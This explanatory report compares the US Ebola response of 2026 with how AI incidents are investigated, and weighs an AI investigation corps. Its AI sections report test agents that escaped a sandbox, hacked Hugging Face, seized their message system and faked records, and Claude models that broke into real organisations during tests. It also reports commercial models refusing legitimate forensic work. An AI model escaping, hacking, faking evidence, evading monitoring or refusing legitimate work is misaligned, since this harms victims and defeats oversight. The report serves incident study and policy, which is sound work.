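| | West Africa, 2014 | DRC, 2018 | DRC and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early US money | $21 million by August 2014 | $98 million in the first 11 months | $375 million pledged by 19 June |
| CDC opened its operations centre | 110 days after the first confirmed cases | 10 months after | 2 days after |
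| CDC staff in the affected countries | 5 sent to Guinea at the start | 5 at the start, 17 by May 2019 | 23 in the DRC, over 100 in Uganda |
| Agency in charge | USAID | USAID | State Department |
| Relations with WHO | active partner | active partner | limited, after US withdrawal |

They concluded that the government had moved about as fast as before and had offered more money sooner. Their figures also weaken the comparison with 2018, because the number of Americans present can't explain much of the difference between the two outbreaks. In 2018, CDC withdrew its first five people from North Kivu after a few days because of the fighting. Nine months into that outbreak, it had only 17 staff in the country, fewer than in June 2026. The earlier outbreak ended with 3,470 cases, but responders had a vaccine and gave it to more than 236,000 people.

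By 12 June, the State Department had committed $270 million of the $375 million pledged. The White House had asked Congress for another $1.4 billion, which Congress had not approved by July. Bloomberg Government's *US Ebola Spending Plunged 99% in Five Years Since Last Outbreak* (2026) shows how little the United States had been spending before the outbreak. Some decline is normal after a large outbreak ends, but emergency money can't retroactively fund surveillance in earlier years.

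The administration denied that its changes had hampered the response. A senior State Department official told reporters that Ebola programmes had carried over from USAID, that many experienced staff had stayed, and that no USAID person or programme in the region would have detected the outbreak. HHS said that CDC remained "fully equipped" to respond. Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed WHO for identifying the outbreak late, though he acknowledged that it had begun in a remote area of a country at war.

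A former USAID official who had worked in the DRC agreed that the agency had no programmes in Ituri, but said it could have coordinated donors, charities and health officials, and got people and supplies where they were needed. This is compatible with the State Department's claim about detection, and is probably the stronger criticism. Fiona Havers, a former CDC epidemiologist who went to Liberia in 2014, said that USAID's contractors had set up clinics, imported ambulances and contacted people with suspected Ebola. After 2025, many of those organisations closed their programmes or dismissed their health workers.

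### What the cuts can and can't explain

The evidence doesn't justify calling the outbreak the "documented consequence" of withdrawn aid, as ISGlobal (2026), a global health institute in Barcelona, did. The virus was rare, the common tests missed it, the nearest suitable laboratory was far away and the area was at war. Any of these could have delayed detection even if USAID had kept its whole budget. In 2014 Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it, although no comparable cuts had taken place.

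The cuts may still have lengthened the delay. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, said that much of its American funding for outbreak preparedness in eastern Congo ended in March 2025, and that weaker surveillance contributed to late detection. It had staff in the area and knew what work it had stopped, but it also had a financial interest in saying so. A delay of even a few weeks could have done serious harm in an outbreak that passed 1,000 confirmed cases within 40 days of the start of the response. But nobody has shown that staff at any of the closed surveillance sites would have recognised the disease.

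Michaud told Kent and Hansler in May that it was hard to see how the cuts could have had no effect on surveillance and response in the two countries. His finding in July that Washington had responded quickly doesn't contradict this, because a government can announce money four days after an outbreak is confirmed and still have helped delay the confirmation.

The effect on supplies is easier to trace. Aid workers had to fly in gloves, masks and gowns that health facilities had previously kept in stock. The CDC lists shortages of protective equipment among the reasons health workers became infected. The link between lost funding and these shortages is fairly direct, but other donors also cut their aid in 2025, and the American share of the damage is unknown.

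The smaller EIS probably made little difference to the number of cases. If the corps had kept its 172 officers of 2023 and sent all 85 extra officers to the DRC, they would have equalled about 3% of the tracers needed there. They could have been valuable as supervisors and analysts, but they would have faced the same roadblocks and shortage of tests. The US government also might not have let them near the outbreak, since it kept its staff away from the front line in 2018.

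### Keeping the officers and losing what they depend on

An EIS officer is still a trainee and needs an experienced epidemiologist to catch mistakes. CDC lost many of the people who could do this. The 500 or more who had retired by June 2025 were presumably among its longest-serving staff, and the recent fellowship graduates who were dismissed included some of their likely successors. Demetre Daskalakis, who resigned as head of CDC's centre for respiratory diseases in August 2025, said a year later that acting officials were running over 80% of the agency's centres. He was a severe critic of the administration, but CDC itself also had only an interim head during the outbreak. In a survey of Braden's centre, half of the 340 employees who replied described their morale as low, although about 90% were proud of the work.

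Officers also depend on laboratories, as the missed diagnoses in Ituri show, and keeping every officer would not have solved the CDC's laboratory or contracting problems. At a staff meeting in June 2025, CDC's leaders said that the layoffs had forced them to decide which specimens to store safely first, and that the agency was struggling to issue new contracts. Cuts had also reportedly reached the Laboratory Leadership Service, which trains laboratory scientists much as the EIS trains epidemiologists, though HHS later exempted the program from the hiring freeze.

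Finally, a corps needs an invitation and partners to work with when it arrives. The United States left WHO before the outbreak, and for the first time it responded to Ebola without formally coordinating with the organisation. The joint response plan issued by the DRC, WHO and the African Union's health agency still named CDC as a co-leader for surveillance and laboratories, but former USAID officials said the abrupt cuts had lost the United States goodwill among Congolese health officials. American health funding for the DRC was already due to fall over time under an agreement the two governments signed in February 2026.

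By the summer of 2026, HHS had begun hiring for about 12,000 positions, roughly enough to reverse its earlier staffing cuts. New employees can fill vacant posts fairly soon, but they will at first lack the experience of people who had led several Ebola responses. The EIS officers who started in July 2026 will finish their training in 2028, and most will need several more years of casework before they can supervise others in an outbreak like this one.

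## Who investigates AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

A health department that can't cope with an outbreak can ask CDC for investigators. After the largest AI incidents of 2026, the companies whose models caused them did most of the investigating, and decided which outsiders could help and what those outsiders could see. New laws require AI companies to report some incidents to a public authority, but few authorities have both the power and the staff to investigate them.

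### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the cause

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped an isolated test environment and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the activity. The company called in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It also had AI models read a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2,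 a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the agents.

OpenAI had received warnings before the break-in. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives the sequence of events summarised in the table.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue |
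| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a system that supplied agents with software | Staff found that agents had taken control of the system, and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI had not noticed |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
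| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day, 24 days after the first alert in the table.

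Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 27 June its staff had enough information to connect an alert with a test, but they did not think the activity was dangerous enough to stop. Better monitoring might not have changed that decision.

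OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test. It also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The outside investigators did not check this claim.

### Three outside investigators

OpenAI (2026) said in a 29 July update that it had used CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its understanding of what the agents had done on OpenAI's network and on Hugging Face's. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They produced a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

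The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there in total. They published on 26 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free access to its models, and they used about $400,000 worth for their analysis.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. To check for gaps, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that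 had produced them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as set. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the motive.

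Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Even if the average was only one million tokens:

- words per transcript = 1,000,000 × 0.75 = 750,000
- reading time at 250 words a minute = 750,000 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 50 hours
- reading time for 1,300 transcripts = 50 × 1,300 = 65,000 hours

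Three people working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 11 years for the reading, so the investigators gave most of it to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. One assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one transcript, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The assistant reading it didn't clearly call this deceptive, and a second assistant suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

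METR did not notice any assistant lying but was not confident it would have caught one that did. It also wrote that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors. But the team could not have covered this much evidence in six days without the assistants.

### What the investigators could not establish

The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also meant nobody could rerun the model in the same situation with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.

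The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. The fakes that investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could have missed better ones. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control over the system that held their messages, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered them in any important way, but could not rule it out.

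Other gaps came from the agreement with OpenAI, which limited the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had previously proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded:

- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
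- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate

OpenAI also chose the period, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the joint report. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first unauthorised messages in May and their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the start as 7 July, which is when nearly all the transcripts begin.

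OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. It allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private version quoted more than 100. METR could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it reported no removals beyond those marked in the text. One of the marked removals concerned how the main model was trained.

The investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this had influenced some of their judgements during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure, however honest they are.

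On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has to American air crashes. The criticism of the terms is fair, but OpenAI did not have to give outsiders any access, and it gave the team more data and time than it had first agreed to.

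### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic discovered its incidents because OpenAI had announced one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything.

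The search missed a fourth incident, from January, because the original set left out some of the test runs with internet access. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, before outsiders had begun their own investigation. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. Anthropic says this turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

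Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well they act as their developers intend). The tests had internet access by mistake, and the models' written reasoning described everything they encountered as part of a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic decided it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were willing to risk harm to complete a task.

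Part of the evidence came from the kind of experiment METR could not run on OpenAI's main model. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, from points partway through its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Investigators could not have learned this from the logs alone. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own model, though the conclusion was less favorable to the company than its earlier one.

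METR then agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can take as long as it thinks necessary. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than OpenAI's in July, though Anthropic had more time to arrange them.

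Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Technical staff in government can therefore find incidents without waiting for a company to report them, but their tests can also cause incidents.

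Other public bodies record incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that includes *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written summary of the three incidents disclosed in July. Such a register can help people count and compare incidents, but others must investigate them.

### Duties to report

Three laws cover the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds deadlines. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

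| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | |
| | Deaths | 10 days | |
| | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | |
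| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving large developers' frontier models | 72 hours | State government |

The European duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a company used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train them. California's duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, but only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke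 it.

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would not count as a loss of control in California. It might count as deception, because agents faked some of their records during a test of hacking ability rather than honesty, but a lawyer could argue either side. In Europe, the cybersecurity breach category looks like a better fit, but the main model was an internal prototype, and it is less clear that the duty covers such models.

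Faster reporting would have changed little in this case. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident one day after linking it to its own agents, sooner than the five days allowed in Europe or the 15 in California. The long delay came earlier, when staff had seen warnings but not understood them. The reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, so they can't speed up discovery. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and the deadlines would not have started in that time.

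### Public powers and public staff

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to them, including their source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

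The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it has no legal right to enter a company or take its records, so it depends on companies' cooperation. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency and also works with companies by voluntary agreement. Both bodies exist mainly to test models and do research. Their staff have relevant skills, but staff totals don't show how many people could leave that work to investigate an incident.

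Under California's law, the state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not create a technical team to examine the evidence. The police can obtain evidence by court order, but their job is to find out whether somebody committed a crime, and they may be able to do that without explaining why a model behaved as it did.

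In a short passage on incident response in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the federal government told the standards agency, including CAISI, to work with industry so that incident-response teams have suitable standards, methods and equipment for AI, such as "fly-away kits" that they can take to a site. It also told CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to revise its response guides so that federal security officers consult AI officials. These measures would help existing cybersecurity teams deal with AI, but would not entitle them to see a company's transcripts or run its models.

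The administration has since relied on companies to arrange outside scrutiny. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It cites both the accord and a commitment Anthropic made before signing it, so the accord may not have been the reason. SecureBio and Accenture were also working with Anthropic as evaluators, and Hugging Face was among the organisations in early talks.

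### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who already work inside a company could start on an incident sooner than METR did at OpenAI, where more than two weeks passed between the end of the intrusion and the first visit. They would also know the systems and the people. But there are few of them, and their main task is to judge risks before anything goes wrong. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who said the METR team had six people and could not audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Responding to a serious incident would take them away from that work.

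OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement, which happened to begin on the day it announced the Hugging Face incident. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents, but only on OpenAI's devices and accompanied by its staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could also redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI said it had fixed in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

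Wide access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason to keep research methods secret, but it would be harder to accept after an incident, when another company might need the same details to prevent a repeat.

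## Would a field-epidemiology corps work for AI incidents?

The outsiders who investigated the AI incidents of 2026 came at a company's invitation, and most had other work to go back to. Several American proposals would create something more permanent. Most describe either a reserve of experts the government could call up or a board that would hold inquiries, and neither is quite a corps like the EIS.

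### Proposals for reserves and boards

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that the federal government had too few AI security specialists for a national security crisis, and that hiring more would take months when they could be needed within days. It proposed a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts from several sectors who already held security clearances and could start work at once. It also recommended "zero-hour" contracts, which agencies would sign in advance and activate in a crisis.

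President Trump adopted a similar idea in a June 2026 memorandum, which provides for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", according to Gokmen's *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise* (2026). ARI's *America’s military is racing to integrate AI* argues that Congress should write such a reserve into law so that it lasts. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for a part-time Tech Force Reserve. The idea is older in cybersecurity. Nextgov's *It’s Time to Organize Volunteer Hackers, Think Tank Says* (2018) describes a plan for civilian volunteers, vetted in advance, to do the less sensitive work after an attack and free a city's IT staff for the rest.

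Two bills would each create a board to investigate incidents. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the first in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that his board would have five members, could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also collect anonymous reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In November, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced the second, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, this board could not regulate companies or assign liability.

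The bills' prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which should help Markey. But Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto Markey's bill.

None of these plans appears to be modeled on the EIS. The volunteer corps of 2018 was modeled on the Civil Air Patrol and volunteer firefighters. Some policy analysts have called for a "cyber CDC", but that would be an agency rather than a corps of investigators in training. The comparison that follows is therefore new, and there has been no trial run to inform it.

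### A supply of ordinary cases

A field-epidemiology corps needs outbreaks that are frequent, mostly small and varied enough for trainees to learn from. Public health has plenty of them, and a trainee who makes a mistake while investigating food poisoning at a banquet rarely does much harm.

AI incidents look plentiful too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that one public database had 905 entries and another had 657 in May 2024. However, anyone can submit an entry, and many entries need no technical investigation, such as one about a dispute over the material Adobe used to train its Firefly model.

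The size of the caseload also depends on what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some definitions include near misses, while others, such as the European Union's definition of a serious incident, cover only harm that has happened. It is also unclear whether the same failure in a thousand deployments counts as one incident or a thousand. For training purposes it is closer to one, since an officer would learn little from the hundredth case.

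A corps would probably have to get most of its practice from near misses. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four severe incidents, so serious cases seem to be rare. But companies deal with many everyday failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Most of these were presumably ordinary faults, but an agent that deletes a customer's files or uses a password nobody gave it would be a good case for a beginner. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI. Until one exists, a corps could not count on having enough cases.

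### Requests for help and access to evidence

In public health, the party that asks for help usually controls much of what the investigators need. A state health department can open its records, get investigators into a nursing home and put them in touch with patients. If one patient refuses an interview, the investigators can ask others.

In AI incidents, the victim and the holder of the evidence are often different organisations. Hugging Face could show investigators its own logs, but the agents' written reasoning was on OpenAI's computers. At least two organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed, so they couldn't have asked anyone for help. A corps that waited for victims to call would miss unnoticed break-ins and see only part of the evidence in other cases.

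*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators are likely to need: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The developer usually holds much of this. Because only a few companies make the most capable models, one refusal could end an inquiry. But a corps could also get to know every major developer's systems before an incident, because there are so few of them.

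European law gives a corps little to build on. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that providers of AI systems must investigate their own serious incidents but are not specifically required to report what they find. The code of practice asks more of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would go much further. A company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then demand enough information to investigate, and could order all relevant companies to improve their security.

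A corps would need a power like that behind it, or a standing invitation from each developer. Even a subpoena might not be enough, because investigators can use it to get transcripts and emails, but to run a model again with one detail changed, they need access to the company's computers or a copy of the model. Lawmakers would have to provide for that access explicitly.

### Postings inside companies

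CDC's practice of posting EIS officers to health departments works because the department gets a capable employee, CDC hears about outbreaks early, and neither has much reason to hide an outbreak of food poisoning from the other. However, Kahn (2008) noted that many of CDC's people in these departments were trainees, and relayed the view that CDC should station highly trained epidemiologists in field offices, as the FBI does with its agents.

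The objection is stronger for an AI company. A trainee there would work with people who understood the systems far better, and would learn secrets that a competitor would pay for. Anthropic has given outsiders "employee-like access", but they were experienced evaluators from METR.

Liability may be the bigger obstacle. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. If an officer wrote up a small break-in in March and a similar agent did serious damage in September, the March report would be excellent evidence that the company knew. Its lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep officers away from small incidents, which are the ones a corps most needs.

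Senator Josh Hawley replies that liability gives companies "every incentive" to keep their products safe. He may be right that it would prevent some incidents, but it could also make companies less candid about the ones that still happen.

Aviation offers a partial solution. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability and have an independent authority investigate. It warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports, or regulators to politicise them. The ROOT CAUSE Act follows the same principle, but declining to assign liability doesn't stop a prosecutor or an injured customer from using the facts a board publishes. A rule could keep officers' notes out of court but leave the company's own records open to prosecutors. The company could then speak freely to an officer without gaining a way to hide evidence.

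Officers could also work for organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, electricity companies and city governments. These hosts have fewer AI specialists than developers do, so an officer would be more useful to them. The hosts would still worry about being sued, but would have less reason than a developer to defend the model. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident are often scattered among developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model, and that nobody sees them all. Officers spread across host organisations might notice a pattern that no developer could.

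### Two years of service at government pay

The EIS can recruit people for two-year posts because its training leads to a recognised career, and most of its graduates stay in public health. An AI corps would compete for people who could earn far more at a leading company. The America First Policy Institute says that pay caps, slow hiring and rules requiring officials to sell investments make the government uncompetitive with industry.

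A corps of 60 would cost a manageable $30 million a year, assuming $500,000 per officer including overheads. That is about a fifth of the $145 million the NTSB requested in its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. But federal pay rules may not allow an agency to pay the salaries this assumes. Some good people would accept less. The EIS still attracts far more applicants than it has places, and many of them are presumably doctors who could earn more elsewhere.

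A short term creates a conflict of interest that public health largely avoids. An officer who hopes to join a developer after two years has a reason not to offend it. Congress could ban officers from working for the companies they had investigated, but there are so few large developers that a ban would rule out many of the best jobs and discourage applicants.

Skills would also become outdated faster than in epidemiology. CDC still teaches new officers with data from a church supper in 1940, because attack rates work the same way now. A technique for reading an agent's written reasoning may be useless as soon as developers change how their models reason. Replacing half the corps every year would help, since each class would bring current knowledge. But EIS officers learn from supervisors who may have twenty years of outbreak experience, and nobody has investigated AI agents for that long.

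Such supervisors could teach the more durable skills, including preserving evidence before somebody deletes it, interviewing engineers who may be worried about their jobs, and doubting an explanation that fits too neatly.

### A shared method for systems that can deceive

Field epidemiologists everywhere follow much the same steps, so an investigator from the Democratic Republic of the Congo could be useful in Guinea within days. But Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". Researchers have tried fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could have caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a framework for finding causes in the system's design, in its surroundings and in mistakes such as misreading a request. Neither is yet a common professional method.

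Epidemiology could lend it some of the basics. About 700 of the 1,200 or so agents that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face intrusion joined the attack:

- attack rate = 700 ÷ 1,200 = about 58%

An epidemiologist would want to know whether the rate was higher among agents with impossible tasks than among the rest. The agents were also influencing each other, so an investigator would have to look for spread from one agent to another, as with measles, and couldn't assume that a shared source had affected each agent independently.

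Investigators of AI incidents have a great advantage over field epidemiologists because they can put a copy of a model back in the same situation and change a single detail, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Epidemiologists could not rerun the Lycoming outbreak by serving the vanilla ice cream again to see who fell ill.

Unlike bacteria, AI systems may act strategically. An agent can fake its records, as some did in July, or behave well because it recognises a test. Investigators therefore have to check a model's account of its own motives against evidence that doesn't depend on it.

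Publication is also riskier for AI incidents, because developers train models on large amounts of public text. A report that explains how investigators caught a model's deception could help a later model avoid being caught. CDC doesn't face this risk when it explains exactly how it traced an outbreak. An AI corps might have to keep some of its best cases private, which would make them harder to use for teaching outside the corps.

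AI assistants will probably do much of the investigating, because people can't read the evidence fast enough. Each officer could then do more, but the corps would need a large computing budget. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models on one investigation. At that rate, 40 investigations a year would cost $16 million, more than half the assumed cost of employing 60 officers.

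The officers' main job might become checking the assistants. They could hide known events in a set of transcripts and see whether an assistant found them, or give the same transcripts to models from different developers. Trainees would still need to read some evidence themselves, or they might never learn what an assistant tends to miss.

### Former officers as a reserve

Many of the former officers CDC might call work for health agencies, but former officers of an AI corps would more often work for AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that most of the relevant expertise is already outside the federal government.

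This would keep their technical knowledge fresh, but it would also make many of them hard to use. Suppose a corps had 100 former officers, of whom 60 worked for five large developers, 12 at each. After an incident at one developer, the 12 who worked there could not credibly investigate it. If the company also refused to open its records to competitors' employees, the government would lose the 48 at the other four developers too, leaving only 40.

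Another weakness of the reserve proposals is that somebody can hold a security clearance without ever having investigated an incident. The rapid response roster that CDC set up after the West African Ebola epidemic is a better model, and an AI reserve could also require its members to join at least one real investigation a year.

### How many officers for how many incidents

Nobody knows how many AI incidents a year would justify sending a team, so every input here is illustrative. This estimate assumes 40 such incidents a year, teams of three, and a corps of 60 officers who each work 220 days a year. It also assumes that a case takes each team member 20 working days, based on the roughly four weeks between METR's agreement with OpenAI and its published report.

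- cases per officer per year = 40 × 3 ÷ 60 = 2
- share of working time = 2 × 20 ÷ 220 = about 18%

Two cases a year is more than the one Epi-Aid that the average EIS officer does, though EIS officers also do local investigations. Canadian trainees reported more, at 3.3 outbreaks a year. The table shows how quickly the two-case figure changes.

| Assumption | Incidents a year | Team size | Officers | Cases per officer per year | Share of working time |
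|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 3 | 60 | 2 | 18% |
| Only serious incidents | 10 | 3 | 60 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Many near misses | 200 | 3 | 60 | 10 | 91% |
| Smaller corps | 40 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 73% |
| AI replaces one team member | 40 | 2 | 60 | 1.3 | 12% |

With only ten incidents a year, an officer would work on one case in two years. However busy its members were with other work, the corps could hardly claim to be in practice at investigating incidents. Better AI tools would reduce that practice further by allowing smaller teams, which would leave each officer with fewer cases to learn from.

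Now suppose that one large event takes 45 officers for three months, leaving 15, or five teams. In 55 working days those teams could finish about 14 cases:

- cases finished = 5 teams × 55 ÷ 20 = about 14
- cases arriving at 40 a year = 10
- cases arriving at 200 a year = 50

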